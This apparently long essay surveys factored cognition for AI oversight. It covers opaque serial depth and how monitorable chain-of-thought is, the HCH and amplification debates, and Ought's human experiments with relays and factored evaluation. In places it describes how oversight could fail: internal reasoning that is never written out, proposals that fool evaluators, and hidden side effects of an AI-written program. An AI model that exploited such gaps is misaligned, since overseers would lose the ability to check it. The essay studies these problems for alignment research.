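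Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removes this limit. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so a later pass can continue from an earlier one. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), this is the only way for results from later layers to get back to earlier layers in a standard transformer. The paper calculates that the longest chain of simple operations in a single pass is at most 4,490 operations in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 in the largest.

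Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and n is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to this, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it. If the same model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its longest possible chain grows to about 50 million operations.

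Each token holds little information, however. A token chosen from 150,000 possibilities carries about 17 bits, so a model would need at least 120 tokens to write one 617-digit number from a time-lock puzzle.

The depth of a single pass has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with written reasoning whose depth exceeded 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have added sequential steps mainly by having models write more.

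A model that has to write in order to reason at length leaves intermediate states that others can check, which is useful for oversight. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. Some newer designs would increase it greatly by feeding a model's internal numbers back into it instead of words. A thousand such steps in the 60-layer model would allow a chain of about five million operations with nothing written down.

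DiffusionGemma, a Google model, generates many tokens together and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at no more than 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if people can't read the intermediate states, and no more than 1.1 times if they can. A model may not be able to use all of this depth, though. Liu and colleagues proved that some diffusion models can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, however many rounds they run. The proof covers well-trained models that produce an answer of fixed size and use a constant-depth network in every round.

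A low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow what a model writes. Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary written reasoning as readable even if training has made it garbled, because they wanted a measure developers could calculate before training a model. They note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, for reasons that are still unclear.

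### Worst cases and everyday problems

P-completeness is about the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may work for most of the cases that come up in practice. They give the example of Sudoku, where people can fill in many of the blanks independently in an easy puzzle, but each blank depends on others in a hard one. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) makes a similar point about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even if the answer is no, Fortnow writes, existing tools may work well on the problems people care about.

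An approximate answer may also not require a long chain of steps. You would have to follow billions of collisions to predict where one molecule of a gas will be in a second, but you can predict the pressure of the gas without following any of them. Many practical decisions need only a coarse prediction of this kind.

The classes also describe how difficulty grows, so they can be a poor guide to problems of a particular size. If NC and P differ, the span of a P-complete problem must grow faster than any power of log n, but it could grow as slowly as n⁰·¹. For a million gates, n⁰·¹ is about 4, while the square of log₂ n, a span that counts as fast, is about 400. Even a proof that some problems are inherently sequential would not show that any particular problem needs a million steps one after another.

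The length of the chain in a research project depends on how often one finding determines what to look at next. Suppose a project takes one person 2,000 hours, and 200 of those hours have to come in order. A thousand people could finish it in under 202 hours if dividing up the work took no time. If 1,900 of the hours have to come in order, no number of helpers can save more than 5% of the time. We cannot learn from complexity theory which case is closer to how research works.

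## Could many people with minutes each replace one person with years?

A crowd could plausibly choose a house as well as one person with years to spend on it, an example Ajeya Cotra gave in 2021. The buyer is open to hundreds of cities with dozens of neighbourhoods each, and cares about dozens of things, such as safety, price and whether there is anything fun to do. With enough time, the buyer would look at every neighbourhood in turn. If the buyer had many clones instead, one could check one feature of one neighbourhood, another could combine the findings about that neighbourhood into an overall judgement, and others could compare neighbourhoods two at a time until only one was left.

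With 300 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features, the clones would make 270,000 checks, 9,000 overall judgements and 8,999 comparisons. At 15 minutes each, this is 72,000 hours of work, or 36 working years. The longest chain of steps that must be done in order is one check, one judgement and 14 rounds of comparisons, so the buyer could have an answer in four hours.

The example suits a crowd because the buyer can list everything that matters before anyone starts looking. Someone who visited the cities in person might discover in the tenth that they can't stand the sound of trains at night, and would then judge the first nine differently. People who disagree about factored cognition mostly disagree about how often hard thinking involves discoveries like that.

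### Thinking for 10,000 years

Cotra was answering John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who saw no reason to expect HCH to match one person thinking for a long time. Nobody in the tree thinks for long, so Wentworth considered HCH more like an infinite bureaucracy. Christiano replied that he hoped it would match, but that nobody knew whether it would. He also thought it unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" would mean, and saw HCH as one way to make the phrase precise. People tend to assume that such a thinker would still want what they wanted at the start. Christiano noted that this isn't guaranteed in HCH, or in a real person who somehow lived that long.

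Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the comparison didn't have to be literally true for supervising AI, as long as a large team of copies of a non-expert could do as well as an expert. Suppose a business owner knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law. After a year of study, the owner could draft a good one. The hope is that a huge number of copies of the owner, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, could draft it without any of them studying for a year. This version is easier to test because the team's work can be compared with that of real experts, while nobody has spent 10,000 years thinking.

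### A method that nobody in the group could learn

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) gives many copies of one agent, each living for a day, the task of together inventing Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. Each copy is bright but starts out knowing only arithmetic, and by the end of its day it can understand algebra.

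Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. The Hessian is a table that records how the slope of the error in each direction changes as one moves in any direction. For a million parameters, it would have a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses this curvature to choose better steps without writing out the table. It needs only the table's effect on one direction at a time, which a computer can find from how the slope changes over a tiny step in that direction.

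You can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because he knew of no similar everyday comparison that would let somebody without calculus use it in a design. If there is one, a person who doesn't understand calculus is very unlikely to think of it.

The copies could succeed in a way that defeats the purpose. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out that short-lived workers can simulate any computer, as long as they can refer to stored data without reading all of it. Each worker looks at one square of an imaginary machine's tape, follows a rule and writes one symbol. Enough workers could therefore run any program, including an AI that invents the method, without any of them needing to know algebra.

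This would solve the ability problem but remove the reason for trusting the result. Developers put people in the tree so that people's aims shape every split and combination. Yudkowsky compared the workers to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. If the room ordered a meal, the person inside couldn't make it order the dish they liked. Likewise, honest workers might be free to refuse any step but wouldn't know which to refuse, because they don't understand the method or what the program is using it for. The developers would have to know that the program itself was safe, which is the problem they started with.

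Christiano agreed with much of this, including that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful computation and that amplification fails if they do. But he thought harmful aims arise only when something in the system is optimising in a way that produces them. He planned to start with weak agents that don't optimise in this way, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process.

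Christiano made a modest claim about ability, that amplification works no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. Yudkowsky had illustrated the limit with a Go-playing network that improves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. If a second network learns to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, it will save time but won't get past that point, because nothing outside the network shows which moves are better. Christiano didn't consider this a strong objection. He expected people, even with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face.

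Yudkowsky agreed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do well, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent fire or the wheel. Christiano thought their disagreement came from different views of how far cognitive work can be divided. He hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run experiments on them. Shah, who summarised the exchange in a newsletter, had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be split, but was optimistic that experiments could settle the question.

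In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a reader argued that some problems, such as working out how to copy a human mind into a computer, need at least a year of reasoning by one competent scientist. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, would really fail to match one scientist with a year. The group would have about 1,900 times as much working time. He could imagine the group failing on problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people have to handle intuitively, or if each scientist saw fewer than 100 bits, but he could not imagine it failing on this problem. The reader conceded that a week might be long enough if it took only a day or two to learn what earlier scientists had found, but 30-minute sessions still seemed far too short to the reader.

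### Results without visible steps

A friend once gave the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of any length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to his mind.

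Shah described this as a key intuition against factored cognition. It doesn't seem that anyone could break such flashes into steps, so they would be the hard cases.

This particular puzzle is less hard to divide than the story suggests. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. Once one person has worked that out, 451 others can each test one street length, and one of them will find that n is 288 and x is 204. Anyone can check this, since the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. But the search doesn't reveal the general solution, which comes from

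√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting this off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, equals (2n + 1)/(2x) for some solution, and 577/408 is the one for n = 288 and x = 204. The crowd would have an answer but would not know about this pattern.

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asks whether a tree of people could know everything known to an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu thought explicit steps were enough to check such results, because mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 claims. But he doubted that such steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the claims, and he knew of no mathematician since Ramanujan who had reasoned in that style.

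Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, argued that Ramanujan's thinking differs from ordinary thinking only in degree. You can't observe how your brain works out where a ball will land, or how "forty" comes to mind when you read 8 × 5. Most of the steps in any thought are hidden, but we speak of intuition only when we can't explain the result afterwards. Everyone has some operations that feel like single steps, and for a chess professional these include judging a position at a glance.

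A tree of people can't divide these operations any further. In HCH, somebody still has to solve the original problem once the subanswers come back, and Harth pointed out that this step is indivisible by definition. In Yudkowsky's challenge, even if assistants supplied every relevant fact about curvature, one person would still have to see that the table is unnecessary. The corresponding step in a debate is judging the final statement.

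Harth therefore proposed asking how much harder this remaining step becomes as problems get harder. If it always fits into 15 minutes, a deep enough tree can solve anything. But if it grows even slightly with the problem's difficulty, it will take more than 15 minutes for some problems, and adding more people below won't help.

New operations of this kind usually come from talent and long experience. People often say that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, which is equivalent to 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes. The figure is probably not literally true, but if 40,000 people have one session each, none of them gains the long experience. Harth concluded that a tree can start with an expert's stock of operations but can't add much to it.

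Christiano had a partial answer to this. He thought people could formalise knowledge such as calculus and distribute it among many workers, and that intuition mainly lets people quickly reach conclusions they could work out slowly from the formal rules. Distillation is meant to produce such shortcuts, so the trained model could acquire new operations even if no person did. But this helps only where people can work out the conclusions slowly, and it gives the overseer no new operations for combining the model's answers.

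### Bureaucracies of well-meaning people

In 2022 Wentworth returned to the comparison with bureaucracies in an essay he called deliberately uncharitable and not his considered view. He rejected the defence that HCH differs from a real bureaucracy because everyone in the tree wants to help. He argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and that their organisations work badly because coordination is hard. In his experience, a product designer who can program does far better than a designer and an engineer working together. He expected a business owner who knows contract law to do far better than one who hires a lawyer. Companies would gain a lot from a general solution to this coordination problem, but he didn't think there was one.

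Wentworth also thought that a tree could favour persuasive messages over true ones even if everybody in it meant well. Suppose someone far down ignores their question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, the next person passes it up. If one person in 10,000 does this in a tree of a million, about a hundred such messages compete for attention, and the most persuasive are the most likely to reach the top.

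Wei Dai objected that economists explain the inefficiency of organisations mainly by people wanting different things, whereas copies of one person would want the same things. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who generally shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

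Another reader gave the example of a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what they were allowed to do. They later agreed that anyone could do as they wished if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. They had always trusted each other to be honest, but working out how much an action harms somebody else takes effort, and setting a price spared them most of it. Dai agreed, but pointed out that a tree with unlimited labour can do some detailed and laborious work.

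Shah added that every employee in an office has to learn its procedures, whereas developers who build a tree from copies of one AI model need to establish the procedures only once, so they can use much more elaborate ones. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if the scheme depended on it, proposals should say more about it and people should already be testing it. Shah also noted that 100 rounds of amplification, with two subquestions per question, would approximate a bureaucracy of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use quite different strategies from any human one. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they get bigger.

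They agreed about small teams, each thinking that a few copies of himself would do much better than he could alone. Real offices are a poor test of 15-minute sessions because employees stay for months or years. But coordination is hard even for people with that much shared background, which isn't encouraging.

A third reader pointed out that valuable companies tend to have many employees, so large groups must be able to divide a lot of useful work. Wentworth didn't dispute that some problems divide well, and gave production lines as an example. But he thought a single indivisible subproblem could spoil a whole project. If a project had 100 essential subproblems and each had an independent 99% chance of dividing well, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did.

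### Passing on context

These arguments often fail to separate three obstacles: the effort of passing on context, concepts that take longer than one session to learn, and not knowing how to split a problem that nobody understands yet. Notes, deeper trees of subproblems and longer sessions each help with some of these obstacles more than others.

Notes are the obvious way to pass on context. Ought writes three sessions in a row on a task x as

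H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

Here H is 15 minutes of one person's work, the number is how many sessions remain, and the last item is the partial answer left by the previous person. A chain of these sessions is already much more powerful than a single session, provided people can read and write the partial answers in the time available.

On a long project, the notes may take longer to read than a session lasts. Suppose every hour of thinking adds one minute of notes that the next person must read. After 15 hours of thinking, a worker with a 15-minute session spends all of it reading. A worker with a 40-hour week reaches the same point after 2,400 hours. Longer sessions raise the limit in proportion but don't remove it. One of Christiano's critics expected creative science to run into this limit, with each scientist spending a week digesting the earlier work before being replaced by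 another who did the same.

A deeper tree can help by spreading the context over many people, each of whom reads part of a long document. Christiano suggested that even a theory could be distributed. If the theory describes the one thing that satisfies two constraints, one person can handle the first constraint and another person the second. He asked critics for examples of knowledge that nobody could distribute this way. But workers must know what to ask, so the method could miss contradictions like the ones Fukui hid.

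### Concepts that take longer than a session

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah described a test of this obstacle. People who don't know differential geometry get ten minutes each and are asked to solve the last problem in a textbook on it. None of them has time to read the book. Shah said a tree that begins with ten-minute workers would be unable to do whatever those workers can't.

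Notes don't help much here, because the book is already a set of notes by someone trying to explain the subject. Better notes would have to teach the same concept faster. With a deeper tree, workers can avoid needing the concept by working formally. One looks up a definition, another substitutes a term, and a third checks that a rule applies. They might solve the problem this way after a very large number of steps, but they would then be close to Yudkowsky's clerks, who follow rules without knowing what the result is for. This is harmless in a textbook exercise, because anyone with the right training can check the answer.

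Longer sessions help most with this obstacle, and the benefit comes in jumps. If a concept takes three days to learn, a two-day session is hardly better than a ten-minute one, while a week leaves time to use the concept. Choosing workers who already know differential geometry also solves Shah's problem, but it doesn't help with a concept that nobody has thought of yet, which is why Yudkowsky asked for an invention.

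### Splitting a problem before anyone understands it

An engineer who replied to Wentworth described teams of ten people designing a device. A problem with a laser was sometimes best solved by changing an algorithm, and a problem with a chip by realising that everyone had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. The ten people had to explain things to one another constantly, until their understanding of the project overlapped heavily. The engineer was sure that such a project would collapse if 100 people worked on it instead, each with a tenth of the time.

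In the basic version of amplification, a bad split is permanent, because the person who asked for the answer receives it and moves on. Ought suggested keeping every worker's page open after the first answer, so that later workers can make small improvements, including changes to the list of subquestions. Whenever an answer changed, the system would mark the pages that depend on it as out of date and send them to someone for revision. The person responsible for the laser could then report that the algorithm looks like the better place to intervene, and someone working on a higher-level question could rewrite the plan. Ought had not settled how to choose which page to revise next, and expected the choice to have a big effect on efficiency.

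Adding more levels under a bad split only produces more detailed answers to the wrong questions. The tree could include "How should we split this?" as a separate question, but the people who answer it may understand the problem no better. Ought also considered letting workers inspect the whole tree for faults that no single worker could see. It noted that reasoning about a huge tree in small pieces will probably be hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

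Longer sessions give one person time to try a split, see it fail and try another. They would have helped the engineer, who might sketch an algorithm one day and read laser specifications the next. Debate also reduces the difficulty, because the AI systems choose how to divide the argument. Harth considered an ideal debate almost the same as HCH with a reliable source of good splits. Somebody still has to train debaters that provide those splits.

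### Matching the AI, and judging instead of finding

An overseer only has to keep up with the AI it is training at the time, not match any possible thinker. Christiano expected any gap between the two to stay small, because before developers have an extremely capable AI they will have a slightly less capable one to help supervise it. He wanted the overseer to be smarter than the model in training, and thought that at worst it would be slightly less smart. But an overseer that stops improving would eventually fall behind, so any limit on what the tree can do also limits how capable an AI it can supervise.

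The overseer may also be able to judge answers that it could never have found. Christiano proposed replacing insight with a search, in which many people or models suggest solutions at random and a much larger tree evaluates each one. But a powerful search may turn up a proposal that fools the evaluators, so the evaluation has to be secure as well as competent. Christiano considered it an open question whether people can divide that task.

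An AI's conclusion might also come without a proof. One reader of Zhu's post guessed that the tree would then have to reverse-engineer the AI's reasoning, and that the work this takes could grow faster than any polynomial in the AI's own work. Another suggested a weaker rule: if the AI used N steps, the tree gets k × N steps to understand them, and it treats anything it still can't understand as a problem. This keeps the work of oversight proportional to the AI's, but an overseer who followed the rule would have to reject correct results from someone like Ramanujan if it couldn't understand them within the limit.

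Even when work is easy to test, a test may show only part of what the overseer needs to know. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI writes a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. People can check that it works by running it on a thousand scrambled cubes, and they can divide the cubes among as many people as they like. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, because somebody first has to think of looking for it. Christiano agreed that this was a hard problem. He hoped to solve it by giving a more capable overseer a view of the AI's internal reasoning, and said he would be largely convinced he was doomed if this proved impossible.

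## What happened when people worked on problems in short shifts?

Ought first tested short sessions on real people with a relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and solving one takes some mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players shared a code editor and a document for notes, and could see the original puzzle and everything earlier players had left.

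### Forty puzzles, ten minutes at a time

The 103 volunteers spent 48 hours in total on 40 puzzles and solved four. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and many relays stopped before that programmer would have finished. Only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. One chain of 41 people took up nearly seven hours, which left an average of just over an hour for each of the other 39 puzzles.

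Some chains worked well. Three players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings by building quickly on one another's work. After thirteen turns on another puzzle, the answer was off by only a hundred-millionth, but the puzzle still counted as unsolved.

The 41-person chain was trying to count "step numbers" that contain all ten digits. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656. The players' program recorded which digits each number had used, but one faulty line marked the first digit as unused, so the program would treat 9876543210 as having no 9. The bug was still there when the last player took over, and it is probably why the group didn't get the answer. To see that the line was wrong, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough. A small test could have exposed the problem, because 9876543210 is the only ten-digit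 step number that contains every digit, and the faulty program would probably have found none. Ought listed writing such tests among the strategies that seemed to help.

One participant later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when somebody had left a job that didn't require understanding the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players began labelling their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. Ought found that people usually needed several turns to learn to leave the next player in a better position instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves.

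A participant gave John Wentworth a bleaker account, in which people kept repeating one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. Rohin Shah had predicted something similar before anyone played. For one hard puzzle, he expected a relay to take over 50 times as long as one person, or more than 250 hours. For a 45-minute puzzle, he thought the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes, work out the answer and leave the programming to later players. If the successful relays went like this, they show that some people are quick at puzzles, but not that people can combine ten-minute pieces of thinking.

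Goldhaber and Owain Evans wrote up the experiment in 2020 and concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than solo work on these puzzles. They had no controlled comparison with people working alone. Most players took only a few turns, so they had little chance to develop better methods. Some could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to tell whether the short turns caused the failures. Ought started using regular teams to deal with these problems, but later decided not to continue the project.

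Each person in a relay has to wait for the previous person to finish, so more volunteers could not have made any of the chains faster. The experiment tested how well people can pass a problem on, but not whether they can split it into parts that others can solve at the same time without seeing the whole.

### Trees of questions

Ought built a web app called Mosaic to test that kind of splitting. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and each person usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or split it further. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or about 12 times as long. The groups finished only a few questions, though Ought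 thought they could have solved many or all with more time.

The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Participants also had no settled conventions for simple matters, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a subquestion or give some back. Assigning the work was too hard for a human manager, and software took over. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part.

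Until March 2019, Ought's participants split up questions to answer them. They then began splitting up the work of judging answers that somebody else had written. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the reasons for the change. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and there is little point in using decomposition to rebuild an answer that an expert or a trained model can already give. Answering any interesting question by decomposition had also required extremely large trees. Finally, a model in training can learn from a choice between two answers which is better, whereas an example answer doesn't show how bad a slightly different answer would be.

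The new experiment was a game in which a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read only 650 characters, never enough for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible wrong one, and the judge could ask them up to six questions to find out which answer was honest. Whenever the experts gave competing answers to one of these questions, a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. This continued until a judge could choose without asking any questions. The experts could lie about everything except quotations from the review and where those quotations came from.

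Even with more than 60 participants, Ought had not yet shown by October 2019 that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The trees of questions grew too large here as well. If every judge asks six questions, three levels of questions produce 258 disputes. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore one path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else, which is also how debate saves the judge's time.

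Many of the methods that players found worked only for the rules of this game. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but it now decided that a few people would have to spend concentrated time designing better ones. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. Another suggestion was to have the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before any judge saw it. Ought used such arguments in its next experiment.

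### One step of an argument each

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and estimated either how likely a subclaim was given the quotes, or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

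*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) compared these arguments with two simpler versions, in which judges saw either the claim alone or the claim with a few quotes for and against it. Ought collected 2,722 judgements in total.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
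| Separate steps of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. With the longer arguments, the judges rejected almost all the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. The difference between 65% and 69% could easily be due to chance.

Even these figures are too favourable, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. In the longer arguments, an average of seven or eight people rated each step. The rule that gave 69% accuracy took roughly the lowest rating and rejected the step if it was below 23%, so one sceptic could get a claim rejected. Two other rules, one of which used the middle rating, gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. With only 49 claims, the margin of error around the best result runs from about 55% to 80%, and that doesn't account for choosing the rule after seeing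 the data.

The choice mattered so much because people disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average ratings were mostly above 50% even for claims the experts knew to be false. If a step counts as clearly weak when about a quarter of its judges gave it less than a 25% chance, then nine of the 25 arguments for false claims contained a clearly weak step, compared with one of the 24 for true claims.

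One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and the expert on the other side couldn't easily find a short quote to show that this meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would have seen several hints, including that one of the characters had graduated from college.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history. Every subclaim sounded relevant, but none supported the part about politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes, and no quote could show that this support was missing.

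True claims could fail because the evidence for them was spread out. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes in a way that makes a film sound good, without any one sentence saying that it is. But some failures had nothing to do with splitting. Ought examined 12 true claims that judges had rejected, and found that mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the rejections.

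Ought listed several other weaknesses. Its own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they were told to choose claims that suited the format. Some judges worked on more than one step of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had affected them. The reviews were also short. A review of 5,000 characters takes about four minutes to read, while the experiment used about 32 judgements for each of the longer arguments. Many of those judgements were repeats, which a working system might not need. Even so, the method was not yet working well on a single page of text, although it is meant for whole libraries.

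People can struggle when they have limited access to a text, even if nobody splits up the argument. In an earlier test, crowd workers who could only skim a passage answered questions about it no more accurately when they also read one argument for each of two possible answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that adding counter-arguments didn't help either.

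Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, at first a tool for people who make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven". Elicit later became an assistant for finding and reading research papers. Ought still used decomposition in it, but language models did the small steps.

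### Crowds working on small tasks

Crowd-work researchers had been splitting up jobs for years before Ought's experiments, usually to get useful work from strangers online. In 2010 Michael Bernstein and colleagues introduced Soylent, a word-processor add-on that sent passages to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some workers found places that needed editing, others rewrote them, and a third group voted on the results. The researchers called this find-fix-verify, and they used it because they estimated that about 30% of the responses to open-ended tasks were poor. In a proofreading test, workers found 67% of the errors, while Microsoft Word found 30%. But the test didn't compare the workers with a skilled editor, and a worker who can see a whole paragraph has most of the context needed to correct it.

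The Knowledge Accelerator (Hahn, Chang and colleagues, 2016) was closer to factored cognition because each worker saw only part of the whole. Workers collected passages from the web about practical questions, sorted them into topics and turned them into an article through a series of small tasks. The articles compared well with existing web pages on the same questions. However, the researchers had designed the stages in advance, and the answers were already on the web.

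Harder projects have relied on specialists who do larger pieces. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes software that hires experts online and gives them tasks in sequence, with each person passing work to the next. These teams produced design prototypes, courses and animated films in half the work time of teams that organised themselves, though the comparison involved only 22 people in six teams. It shows that a good plan can save a team time, but it is weak evidence about people who each see only a fragment of the work, because the members had professional skills and knew what they were making.

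A fixed plan can also make it harder for people to adapt. For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied 22 workers in six teams developing websites. The planned sequence of tasks helped them coordinate but often stopped them changing course when they learned something new. Bernstein, who had himself made small tasks work, told Stanford News (*Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*) that humanity's most important goals "cannot be broken down into thousands of independent parts", because people have to adapt and re-plan as they go. Critics of HCH made the same objection.

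Crowds can do some of this re-planning themselves. In one field experiment, Mechanical Turk workers wrote short stories in repeated rounds of revision. In each round, they chose a high-level goal and then broke it into small edits. Their stories were better than those from a process without these shared goals. Workers had to think about the whole story to choose a goal, which a strictly divided process prevents.

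### Programming in five-minute pieces

In microtask programming, a developer gets a short description of one function and a partly finished version of it, then adds and tests one more behaviour. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (Aghayi, 2020) summarises three studies of this method. In the first, nine developers worked together on a simple to-do-list service. They submitted 350 microtasks, taking a median of under five minutes each, and correctly implemented 27 of the 34 required behaviours.

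The work was slower than these figures suggest. According to *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), the developers spent 21 hours on the microtasks they submitted and wrote 216 lines of code and 397 lines of tests, which is about ten lines of code per hour, not counting tests. Before the crowd started, a client with a view of the whole project had also done the most important part of splitting it up, by choosing the data structures and designing the service's interface.

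The second study is one of the few direct comparisons with ordinary work. Twenty-eight developers did either microtasks or traditional programming tasks. In an early summary, Aghayi reported that those doing microtasks could start contributing sooner and that the method shortened the time to a finished product. Aghayi also reported better code and higher individual productivity, and found this surprising. *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022) describes the experiment in full. Faster starts are good evidence that some jobs need much less context than people usually acquire. But the developers were already programmers, and the experiment didn't test whether a crowd could work out a difficult design.

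The telecommunications company NTT tried microtasks on a real project and produced 8,000 lines of code in 14 functions. Developers needed time to get used to the method, and the project benefited from having people whose job was to manage the microtasks. According to *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020), reviewing other people's work took longer than usual, and one engineer had to work out part of the process by trial and error. Microtasks can also take much longer than five minutes in commercial use. In two company projects, one with nine freelancers and the other with eight part-time employees, engineers finished almost all their microtasks within about two hours.

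Debugging is especially hard to divide in advance, as the relay players found. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) explains that testers can often list all their microtasks at the start, but programmers and debuggers have to create new ones as they learn from earlier results. In one earlier experiment, a worker wrote more of a function than the task required, which stopped the system from creating the tasks that should have followed.

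### Mathematicians sharing one conversation

The Polymath projects are the best-known case of many people solving a hard research problem through small contributions. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in large sets. Over 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 mathematical comments and found a proof. Gowers encouraged people to post partial ideas early, before working on them alone for long.

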